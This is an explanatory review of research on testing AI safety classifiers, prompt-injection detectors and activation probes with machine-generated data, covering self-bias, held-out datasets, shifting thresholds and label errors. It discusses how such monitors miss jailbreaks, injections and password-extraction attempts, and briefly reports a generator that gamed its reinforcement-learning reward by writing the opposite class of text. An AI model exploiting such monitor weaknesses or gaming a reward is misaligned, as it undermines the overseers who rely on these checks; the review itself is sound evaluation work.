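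All three models came first on their own tests, but at most one of them can be the best translator. Claude's result is the most striking because it came last on both of the other models' tests.

The researchers ran two more versions to separate writing from judging. In one, the models wrote the texts, but an unrelated automatic metric scored the translations. In the other, the models judged translations of texts that people had written.

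| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Each model had an advantage when it wrote the texts, even if it did not score them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the writing and judging biases compound, because doing both produced a larger bias than writing alone for all three models. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced a larger bias than doing both. The human-written texts differed from the generated ones, so these results are not strictly comparable, but they do not show that the two effects simply add up.

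Part of the advantage seems to come from repetitive writing. Each model's texts were more similar to one another, even across topics, than to the other models' texts. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrase over and over, and Gemini was somewhat better than the other two models at translating these texts without copying the repetition.

More varied texts reduced the bias. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers selected the 50 most similar to the model's other texts and the 50 least similar. When the independent metric scored the translations, self-bias went from −0.240 on the most similar texts to −0.170 on the least similar for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. When the models also judged the translations, the reduction was smaller. Claude's self-bias shrank only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

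Most safety classifiers work mainly in English and other widely used languages, where the evidence for self-bias is weaker. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no self-bias was larger than 0.15 in either direction. For translation from Chinese into English, the effect was hard to measure because nearly every translation scored near the maximum. On a six-point scale, Gemini gave its own translations an average of 6.000 and those of the other two models 5.998.

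The researchers also had the models write and judge general chatbot questions, and they describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.205 in English, almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba.

A biased test can still distinguish models of very different quality. When the three models each tested the same three weaker, openly available models on Bemba, the three rankings agreed. A generated test may likewise be good enough to rule out a very poor classifier, even if it can't show which of two good ones is better.

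### Wrong labels, topics and style

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which part of a generated test favours the model that wrote it. They had seven language models each write questions and answers in mathematics and general language understanding. Because some tests are harder than others, they calculated a relative score by dividing each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test. They defined self-bias as a model's relative score on its own test minus its relative score on an established human-written test.

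The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models get 60% of the questions right on average, a self-bias of 0.103 corresponds to about six percentage points.

The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time. To measure the effect of style, they had each model paraphrase human-written questions but kept the human answers. To measure the effect of topic, they used the model's own questions but had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, stand in for human annotators by rewording and answering them. To measure the effect of labels, they kept the human-written questions but used the model's own answers as the answer key.

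| Part of the test that came from the model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topic | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The answer key accounts for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The likely reason is correlated label error, since the same model wrote the key and took the test. The three effects add up to more than the whole test's bias, so they must overlap, and the percentages are only rough. Even so, a developer who can afford only one improvement should probably pay for independent labels.

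Human-written tests can favor some models too. Some models did worse on every generated test than on the human-written one, and Yuan and colleagues traced this to the human-written questions appearing in those models' training data.

Their remedy, also called Silencer, has the models share topics, paraphrase each other's questions and check each other's answers, and then combines the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests reduced it to 0.022, and giving less weight to tests that disagreed with the rest reduced it to 0.014. Across all the settings they tried, the average correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

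Much of the improvement from combining tests is probably dilution. If three models contribute equally to a test, each wrote a third of it, so an advantage of 0.100 on its own questions becomes about 0.033 overall. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three generators. Dilution would also reduce the advantage of a classifier trained on one generator's output and tested on a mixture, but not if the developer had trained it on the same mixture, because every part of the test would then come from a familiar source.

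In both studies, the model that wrote the test also took it. A safety classifier is usually a different and smaller model, connected to the generator only through its training data. A generated test may raise the classifier's score less than the generator's, because the classifier does not share all of the generator's knowledge and blind spots, or more, because it was trained on thousands of examples in the generator's style. Results from translation and mathematics tests cannot show which effect is larger.

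### Holding out a whole dataset

A more direct approach is to test classifiers on datasets left entirely out of their training. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secret information, as well as ordinary prompts and emails.

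Fomin's classifiers are linear probes. A language model processes each prompt, and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, uses the numbers in one of the language model's internal layers to predict whether the prompt is malicious.

Fomin first evaluated the probes with five-fold cross-validation, which randomly splits the examples into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The alternative, leave-one-dataset-out testing, trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for this test, which left 17.

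With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's area under the curve was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. This means the chance that the probe ranked a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models, and the gap between the two scores ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across the four. All four had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores did not show which would do worst on new data.

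Part of the gap may come from how Fomin combined the results. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so the area under the curve can't be calculated for each dataset separately. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from 17 separately trained probes. If those probes use different scales, pooling lowers the area under the curve even when each probe ranks prompts well, and the best threshold did vary widely between probes.

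The accuracy figures for individual datasets avoid this problem. Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on each with and without training on other examples from the same dataset. The two sets of figures come from different samples of prompts.

| Dataset | Main contents | Same dataset in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
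| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks and hijacked instructions | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | manipulated context | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | attempts to override instructions | 80.2% | 77.7% |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. The false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, which would make the probe useless for screening email, but its performance barely dropped on SafeGuard. The results also depended heavily on the language model. On one dataset of injections hidden in software tools' output, the held-out probe detected 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

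### Do the probes recognise the dataset?

One explanation for these gaps is that a probe learns to recognise datasets instead of attacks, for example by treating every email as harmless.

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% when it used a language model's internal numbers and 96.6% when it used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses those numbers as a large set of features, few of which are active at once.

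High accuracy on this task shows that dataset identity was available to the probes as a shortcut, but it does not prove that they relied on it. The datasets differ in subject and type of attack as well as in format, so a probe that had learned to recognize the attacks themselves could probably also tell many of the datasets apart.

To look for its use, Fomin measured how much the probe's weight on each feature depended on a single dataset. Let w be the weight of a feature when the probe trains on everything, and w₍₋ᵢ₎ its weight when dataset i is left out. Then

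retention = the smallest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all the datasets.

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 for the larger Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, and the share of shortcuts for Llama rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

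Some shortcuts would have been hard to spot. Six of the 14 Llama features were clearly more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack. One of the six lost 97% of its weight when Fomin left out a single dataset.

But removing all 14 features changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 percentage points. Other features carried much of the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

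Fomin also tried seven remedies on the probes:

- Training the probe so that a second classifier could not identify the dataset raised held-out performance by 0.4 points, but the results were unstable.
- Deleting the 16 directions in the internal numbers that best identified the datasets lowered it by 1.75 points.
- Giving smaller datasets more weight, in two different ways, lowered it by 1.0 and 0.5 points.
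- Balancing the types of attack lowered it by 0.8 points.
- Balancing malicious and harmless examples made almost no difference.
- Setting the shortcut features to zero, which Fomin tried on Gemma, raised it by 0.7 points.

The deletion experiment is the most informative of these. Overall performance fell only slightly, but accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset of email injections and fell by 34 points on the tool-output injections. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

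Single-label datasets make shortcuts especially easy, but they don't explain the whole gap. For five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was held out of training.

The datasets include real employees' emails, entries from a public hacking competition and attacks that software inserted into ordinary documents. Holding one out can change the author, subject, format, type of attack and labelling rules all at once, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of the generator. A new generator working from the same policy would change fewer of these factors, so the loss might be smaller.

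A held-out dataset can also closely resemble one in the training data. The probe's average accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, the two collections of harmful requests, was 71% when Fomin held them out one at a time and 45% when both were held out. A developer who holds out one generator's data but trains on data from another model in the same family could have a similar problem.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on 145 unseen ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. These drops do not establish that the classifiers had trained on the public prompts, because Young deliberately wrote the unseen prompts in a less explicit style, and nearly all of them were harmful, compared with under two-thirds of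 the public ones.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

A classifier can rank new examples well and still make many more mistakes on them, because the developer chose its threshold on other data. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured this for three published prompt-injection detectors and for a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, used to detect injections. Biswas set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, then kept that threshold for all the other data.

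The new data included ordinary documents, harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, and documents with hidden instructions that changed the form of the model's answer.

| Detector | Ordinary documents flagged | Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | Attacks missed, original dataset | Hidden instructions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 54.8% | 69.3% |
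| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 14.5% | 19.2% | 53.2% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 2.7% | 13.0% | 83.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 31.2% | 80.5% |

The original dataset had only 399 harmless prompts, so about four of them determined each threshold. The true false-positive rate on similar prompts could have been from about 0.3% to 2.6%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain rates of 14.5% and 39.7% on ordinary documents.

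A classifier can have a high area under the curve and still miss most attacks at a fixed threshold, as Qwen2.5-7B did on the hidden instructions. Its area was 0.909, not much lower than the 0.960 on the original dataset, so it still ranked most attacks above most harmless documents. But it gave both lower scores than before, and at the old threshold it missed four attacks in five. An operator could catch many of these by lowering the threshold. This would not work for ProtectAI-v2, whose area on the same data was 0.424, worse than chance.

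The same thing could happen when a developer chooses a threshold on generated prompts. If the generator's harmless prompts all get very low scores, the threshold that flags 1% of them will also be low, and it may flag far more than 1% of real traffic. A comparison between generators should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at a threshold fixed in advance, as well as the area under the curve.

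### Crossing the generators

None of these experiments isolates how much a safety classifier's score rises when the same generator produced its training and test data. Testing one classifier on two generators is not enough, because one generator's examples may be easier, nor is comparing two classifiers on one test, because one may have had better training data.

Researchers can separate these effects with a crossed design. Several generators write training and test examples for the same policy, with the same topics and the same number of examples. They train one classifier on each generator's training examples, starting from the same base model, and test every classifier on every generator's test set. People who know neither the generator nor the intended label decide which test examples are harmful.

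The following table uses invented sensitivities for three generators. Each row is a classifier, and each column is a test set.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 96% | 86% | 80% |
| Generator B | 91% | 89% | 79% |
| Generator C | 90% | 84% | 82% |

Generator A's test is the easiest and C's is the hardest. A developer with only the first classifier would see a sensitivity of 96% on its own generator's test and an average of 83% on the other two, and might conclude that the shared generator raised sensitivity by 13 points. A developer with only the third classifier would see 82% on its own generator's test and an average of 87% on the other two, and might conclude that the shared generator did not raise sensitivity at all.

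The whole grid gives a better answer. Suppose that each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the training data, an effect of the test's difficulty and, where the generators match, a bonus for the match. Then

match bonus = average of the diagonal − average of the other cells.

Each generator's training data and test set count equally in both averages, so differences in their quality and difficulty cancel out. In the example, the diagonal averages 89% and the other cells average 85%, so the bonus is 4 points. Researchers should calculate the bonus for specificity the same way, and use log-odds instead of percentages when scores are close to 100%, because an easy test leaves little room for a bonus.

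Scoring the same grid a second time with the pipelines' own labels would separate two sources of the bonus. Any bonus that remains with human labels comes from the text, such as its style or choice of topics. If the bonus is larger with the pipelines' labels, the difference estimates how much correlated label error adds. The results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that label error could add more than the text does, at least when the generator makes many labelling mistakes.

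The precision of the answer depends on the number of generators as well as the number of examples. Ten thousand prompts from each of three generators would give a very precise estimate of the bonus for those three but little information about a fourth. Models from different companies would make a stronger test than several versions of one model.

### How far detectors carry over between generators

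No published study appears to have run this complete design with safety classifiers and independent labels. Mazza and Levi's comparison, described earlier, ran a fine-tuned and an untrained classifier on two kinds of test, but used only one generator.

The closest published experiment concerns hallucinations, which are false or invented statements by language models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that detect invented details such as names. The researchers trained a probe for each of five language models on that model's own annotated answers, then tested each probe on answers from all five. They report that the probes worked well on other models' answers.

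In that grid, each probe also read the activations of the model that wrote its training data, so each row's scores reflect the quality of both the model and the data. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers. A second comparison changed only the training data. For probes on Mistral-Small-24B, the area under the curve differed by at most 0.02 between training on that model's own answers and training on those of Llama-3.1-8B.

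*HalluPeer* (2026) provides one row of a crossed design for detectors of false claims in scientific peer reviews. The researchers trained the detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into reviews, then tested them on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. On the first of three tasks, the F1 score changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on average. On the second and third, the changes were generally within 0.05 and 0.02, respectively. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) also reports that detectors trained on one generator's hallucinations worked on another's.

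These results are evidence against a large match bonus, but there are two reasons for caution. Each of the new models in the *HalluPeer* experiment also checked the errors it had inserted, so the labels were not independent. All three models also followed the same instructions, so their errors may have shared features that real reviewers' errors lack. A detector that relied on those features would do well in every cell of a crossed design.

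*HalluPeer* therefore also tested its detectors on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 errors. The best detector found all 20, but with so few errors its true sensitivity could be as low as 83%. Its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If each review counts as one case, that means about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its flags were correct.

Hallucination detectors may also carry over to test sets from a different writer more easily than safety classifiers do, because whether a claim is false often depends on facts or a source document that stay the same whoever wrote the claim. Small differences in wording can determine whether a request is harmful, as can the way a generator interpreted the policy.

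### Changing how the training examples were made

Another experiment kept the test data fixed and changed how a model produced the training examples. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a model to produce bad responses. One was to ask for them with a carefully written prompt. The other was activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state while it writes to push its output towards a chosen quality such as toxicity.

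The researchers studied four kinds of bad response: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness to a source document. For each, they took an existing dataset and replaced the bad responses in its training data with ones from OLMo-2-7B, an openly available language model, leaving the acceptable responses unchanged. They then fine-tuned a detector on the new data and tested it on the original test examples, none of which OLMo-2-7B had generated.

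The best steering setting produced a better detector than prompting for every kind of response except toxicity, but a developer would have had to find that setting. The main experiment tested 28 settings for each kind of response, or 112 in total, and only 29 beat prompting: 19 for unfaithfulness, 8 for sycophancy and 2 for hallucination. Including a further 24 settings that steered only one layer of the model, 41 of 136 beat prompting.

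Comparing the best of 28 steering settings with a single prompted dataset also favours steering. Even if the two methods were equally good, the best of 28 runs would probably beat a single run. The result for unfaithfulness is the most convincing because most of its 28 settings beat prompting.

Stronger steering generally made the responses fit the chosen quality better, but made them less coherent and more alike. The most extreme examples did not improve the detectors, and for sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the settings a judge model rated most successful tended to produce worse ones, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.57. This fits the earlier concern about generators that produce too narrow a range of cases.

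Deshpande and colleagues suggest choosing settings by a combined score for success, coherence and diversity. In the main experiment, this score correlated positively with detector performance for all four kinds of response, but never above 0.49. A developer who used the score would still need to test the finished detector on real examples.

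## Tests on text from outside the generator

Many developers train a classifier on generated text and then test it on text from another source. Recognising the generator's style does not help the classifier on such a test. But the test labels can still come from the generator, and the developer still chooses which texts to include and in what proportions.

### Outside text with GPT-4o's labels

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. This category is broader than harmful requests, since it also covers conversations in which a chatbot gives medical or investment advice. Like Fomin's probes, these probes take a language model's internal activations as input, here from Llama-3.3-70B.

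GPT-4o wrote the 8,000 training examples. It first described pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote a message that might arise in each. The researchers varied the tone, length, language and style of these messages. When they trained a probe on one variety and tested it on another, its accuracy hardly changed. That result would reassure a developer who had no other data, even though GPT-4o had written every variety.

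The researchers also tested the probes on 6,461 items from six existing datasets. Five contain real material, such as medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts about mental health. The sixth, ToolACE, is synthetic but comes from another project. Average item length ranged from 23 to 804 tokens (words or parts of words) across the six datasets, compared with 99 in the GPT-4o data.

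The probes' area under the curve was above 0.99 on held-out GPT-4o text but averaged about 0.916 on the six outside test sets. The chance that a probe ranked a random low-stakes item above a random high-stakes one therefore rose from under 1% to about 8%. The average was above 0.95 on the development data, which the researchers had used to choose among six probe designs. Two of the test sets had no development portion. One of these contained mental health posts, and the probes did worse on it than nearly all the language models in the comparison.

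The best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1 conversation in 100 were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's flags would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and sending flagged conversations to a classifier that uses more compute. They would set the filter to flag 20% to 40% of low-stakes conversations.

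Training on generated text probably explains only part of this weak result. None of the language models in the comparison caught more than 55% at the same false-positive rate, including those that were only prompted and had never been trained on GPT-4o's examples. The outside items may be harder to classify, or some of their labels may be wrong.

Hand-written examples revealed some shortcuts. A probe rated a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its rating when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". The probe could also miss prompts advocating "responsible money laundering".

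### How far to trust the labels

GPT-4o labelled the test items with the same prompt that the researchers used to filter the training data. The prompt did not define "high-stakes" and told GPT-4o to rely on its prior knowledge. The test therefore removes the advantage of a familiar writing style but keeps any errors that the probes learned from GPT-4o's labels. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". Lakara and colleagues used human labels for their real queries, which avoided this problem.

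The researchers also dropped items that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or rated with low confidence, and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes items. Dropping the unclear items probably made the scores higher than they would be on ordinary conversations, as in other tests that leave out such cases.

The study's main contributors checked the labels by rating 20 items from each dataset, with two people rating each item. They agreed with each other 77.6% of the time and with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time. This is stronger evidence for GPT-4o's labels than it may seem, because two people who each independently mislabeled 13% of items would agree with each other about 77% of the time and with perfect labels 87% of the time.

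But the check covered only 120 items. If 5% of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, the expected agreement would be 83%, which is hard to distinguish from 87% in a sample this small. Agreement was also much lower on one dataset of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, many of which require cultural knowledge. The raters agreed with each other 58% of the time on that dataset, and with GPT-4o 75% of the time.

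Even a few wrong labels can greatly lower the sensitivity measured at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 items labelled low-stakes are really high-stakes. A perfect classifier would give those 30 the same high scores as other high-stakes items. To stay at 1%, it could flag only 10 of the 1,000, which would require a threshold so high that its measured sensitivity would be about 33%.

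The 43% figure could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because a probe that had learned GPT-4o's mistakes would give the 30 mislabelled items low scores and not be penalised for them. Independent reviewers could help determine which is true by relabelling the highest-scoring "low-stakes" items and a random sample of the rest.

### Adding a few examples from the intended use

McKenzie and colleagues also trained the probes on some examples from the datasets they would be tested on. As few as 32 examples improved performance noticeably, although the researchers show the gain only on a chart. With more examples, the probes overtook the best prompted language model. The generated data still helped, since probes trained on both kinds of data did better than probes trained only on 256 examples from the target dataset.

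These results suggest that generated data is a good starting point and that local data can fill some of its gaps. However, the training and test examples now came from the same datasets, and GPT-4o labeled both, so some of the gain could come from learning how GPT-4o labels that kind of text.

Collecting 32 suitable examples may also require searching many more conversations than that, because half of the examples were high-stakes. If 1 conversation in 100 is high-stakes, an operator would need to search about 1,600 random conversations to find 16.

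### Generated prompts modelled on real ones

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes two prompt classifiers from Astroware AI, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Astroware trained them on about 1.2 million prompts, most of them generated, and tried to make the generated ones resemble real prompts. For each new example, Astroware gave the generator an "anchor", an existing prompt whose length, tone and vocabulary it had to imitate.

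HaloGuard's paired harmful and harmless prompts share a topic and much of their vocabulary. A request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators detect the fuel used to start a fire. Pairing makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by flagging alarming words.

An early version of the data shows why harmful and harmless prompts need the same treatment. Astroware had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. A random held-out split would have hidden this mistake, as with Karne's indirect prompts.

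Astroware then translated both sides of each pair. Pairing could introduce new shortcuts, because the harmless counterparts each take one of nine approaches, such as legal, historical or clinical, and a classifier might learn to recognise these approaches instead of judging what the user wants. Testing on text from the same pipeline would be unlikely to reveal this.

The company set aside 10,451 generated prompts for testing. It kept each prompt in the same split as its counterpart, variants and translations, so the classifier could not train on a near-copy of a test item. This makes the test stricter than an ordinary random split would, but *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no score on these prompts. The size of any gap between the classifier's performance on generated and outside text is therefore unknown.

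### Seven benchmarks, four of them familiar

Astroware instead reports results on seven public benchmarks. The average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 90.9 for the smaller model and 92.0 for the larger one, compared with 87.0 for the best competing classifier. One table gives the larger model's average as 92.1, and that model's false-positive rate appears as both 3.5% and 4.7%.

Four of the seven benchmarks also supplied anchor prompts. Astroware used only their training portions, so the classifiers should not have seen the test prompts. But the training and test prompts come from the same sources and may share topics, phrasing and labelling habits. The table compares the smaller model's F1 with the best competing score on each benchmark.

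| Benchmark | Supplied anchors | HaloGuard, 0.8 billion | Best competitor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | yes | 83.5 | 75.6 | +7.9 |
| WildGuardTest | yes | 95.9 | 88.9 | +7.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | yes | 87.9 | 86.8 | +1.1 |
| Aegis | yes | 86.7 | 91.4 | −4.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | no | 83.7 | 81.0 | +2.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | no | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | no | 98.7 | 100.0 | −1.3 |

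The average difference is 2.8 points on the four benchmarks that supplied anchors and 0.5 on the other three. This is weak evidence that the anchors helped, because two of the other three benchmarks leave almost no room for improvement and the worst result came on Aegis, which did supply anchors. WildGuard scored only 88.9 on WildGuardTest even though its training data comes from the same source, so training on data from that source does not guarantee a score of 95.9. Astroware could measure the effect by removing one benchmark's anchors, retraining the classifier and testing it on that benchmark again.

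The developers also compared English benchmark scores with scores on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages, at every major training iteration. They used the comparison to adjust the mix of training data. This can make the final scores too high even if no test prompt enters the training data, because the developers keep the choices that happen to suit those tests.

Astroware describes PolyGuardPrompts as a truly unfamiliar test, although much of it is translated from WildGuard's dataset, which also supplied 49,550 of the anchor and other outside prompts. The smaller model's average F1 on PolyGuardPrompts was 86.1. Astroware cites the same average on a second multilingual evaluation as reassurance, but the two are probably the same evaluation. Weighting the second set of results by the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts gives 86.1 for the smaller model and 88.0 for the larger one, matching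 both published scores.

The false-positive rate also varied widely between these outside tests. The smaller model wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts in the multilingual evaluation, compared with an average of 4.3% on the seven English benchmarks. For the Indic group of languages, it wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts.

### Were the missed prompts really harmful?

Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its classifiers' apparent mistakes on the benchmarks and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 731 of them, or 51.5%. By its count, 77% of the apparent misses were label errors, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms were.

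The argument has some merit. The benchmark prompts labelled harmful include a request for "a joke about men" and another for a plan for world domination. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) also report label errors in existing safety benchmarks in *CourtGuard*, which they found by having language models debate whether a response breaks a written policy. Astroware did not excuse all its mistakes either, and accepted that nearly all the false alarms were real errors.

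However, the reviewers judged each case against HaloGuard's own policy, and *HaloGuard 1.0* does not identify the reviewers. A policy narrower than a benchmark's would produce the same pattern of many excused misses and few excused false alarms. HaloGuard's policy is narrower in at least one respect. It counts an insult as harmful only if the user is also asking for something harmful, whereas ToxicChat labels prompts for toxicity. Some of the "label errors" may therefore be disagreements about what a classifier should flag, and an operator who wants to block abusive messages might prefer the benchmark's labels.

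The review also covered only cases in which the classifier disagreed with the benchmark, which is the discrepant analysis that the FDA advises against. After the corrections, the smaller model's F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3 and its miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. Astroware calls the corrected results conservative because it had not reviewed every failure and left the unclear ones as errors. But if annotators often label harmless prompts as harmful, the classifier has probably flagged some of those prompts too, and these count as successes.

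Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless. At its original error rates, the smaller model would miss 95 of the first group and wrongly flag 43 of the second. If reviewers corrected the labels on 77% of the misses and 3% of the false alarms, the false-positive rate would fall from 4.3% to about 3.9%. If the classifier had also flagged one harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful for every four it let through, correcting those labels as well would add about 18 false alarms and raise the false-positive rate to 5.5%.

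### Generated data can help on one test and hurt on another

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, researchers at Apple trained a 300-million-parameter classifier and tested it on four public benchmarks. They do not report its score on text from their own generator, so their results cannot show how much such a test would exaggerate performance. But they used the same benchmarks as they varied the amount of generated training data, so their results can show whether that data helped.

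| Generated examples added | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.492 | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| 100,000 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.859 | 0.776 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.647 | 0.554 | 0.881 | 0.855 |

The first 100,000 generated examples raised F1 on ToxicChat by almost ten points but lowered it on WildGuard by five. With a million examples, all four scores were higher than with none, although the ToxicChat score had fallen from its peak. Many of the generated examples were variations on prompts from ToxicChat and WildGuard, so these two benchmarks partly resembled the training data. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it.

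In another experiment, the researchers trained the classifier further on 10,000 difficult examples they had generated. On ToxicChat, F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.572, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the classifier ranks the prompts, rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The classifier ranked the prompts better, but its threshold no longer suited its scores, a problem some of Biswas's detectors also had.

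The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for examples that the classifier got wrong. The generator soon learned to get the reward by writing harmful text when the prompt asked for safe text, and the reverse. A correct classification could then count as a mistake. Two rounds of this training lowered F1 on ToxicChat to 0.470. A test set from such a generator could make a good classifier look poor, so generated tests do not always exaggerate performance.

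Selecting generated examples that resembled real ones worked better. For a classifier trained on variations of ToxicChat prompts, this raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. But the researchers chose the examples by comparing them with real prompts from ToxicChat's validation set, so this gain is weak evidence that the method would help a product whose prompts are different.

### Where public benchmarks get their prompts

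Some public benchmarks are partly or wholly machine-written. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built WildGuardTest, the test set in *WildGuard*, from 1,725 prompt-response pairs taken from the synthetic part of the pipeline that produced WildGuard's training data. The test set is therefore a human-labeled held-out split for WildGuard and outside text for other classifiers. Its text still comes from language models, although the attack prompts use tactics that the researchers found in real conversations.

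Three people labelled each item, and the majority label was used. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the items and inspected those where its label differed from the human one. Any labels they changed would have moved towards GPT-4's answers. Because GPT-4 was also one of the classifiers they compared with WildGuard, this introduces a small incorporation bias in GPT-4's favour.

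*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to PolyGuardPrompts, introduced a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples that language models also wrote. The researchers extracted rules from more than 150 official policies, had a model write text that broke each rule, and then had a model rewrite the text to comply. The accuracy of the labels therefore depends on whether the models followed their instructions, as it does when developers generate their own tests.

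Scores on this benchmark vary widely by subject. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on examples based on the European Union's AI Act, while WildGuard's ranged from 55.0 on computer code to 86.5 on finance.

Other benchmarks contain only human-written prompts. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison by Artificial Analysis, combines two of these, XSTest and ToxicChat, with WildGuardTest. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, and it includes NVIDIA's classifiers. XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, has 450 hand-written prompts, 250 of them safe. ToxicChat's test set has 5,083 prompts from users of a public chatbot demonstration, about 7% of them toxic.

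Of the three collections, ToxicChat is the closest to a sample of real use, but its data come from a single chatbot demo and were published in 2023. People trying out a free chatbot probably make different requests than a bank's customers or programmers using a coding assistant do. The other two collections were not meant to show how often each kind of prompt occurs.

Combining benchmarks does not solve this problem. Artificial Analysis gives each of its three benchmarks equal weight so that ToxicChat does not dominate the average. As a result, one XSTest prompt counts about as much as 11 from ToxicChat. Equal weights are reasonable for a general comparison but are unlikely to match the mix of prompts in an operator's traffic.

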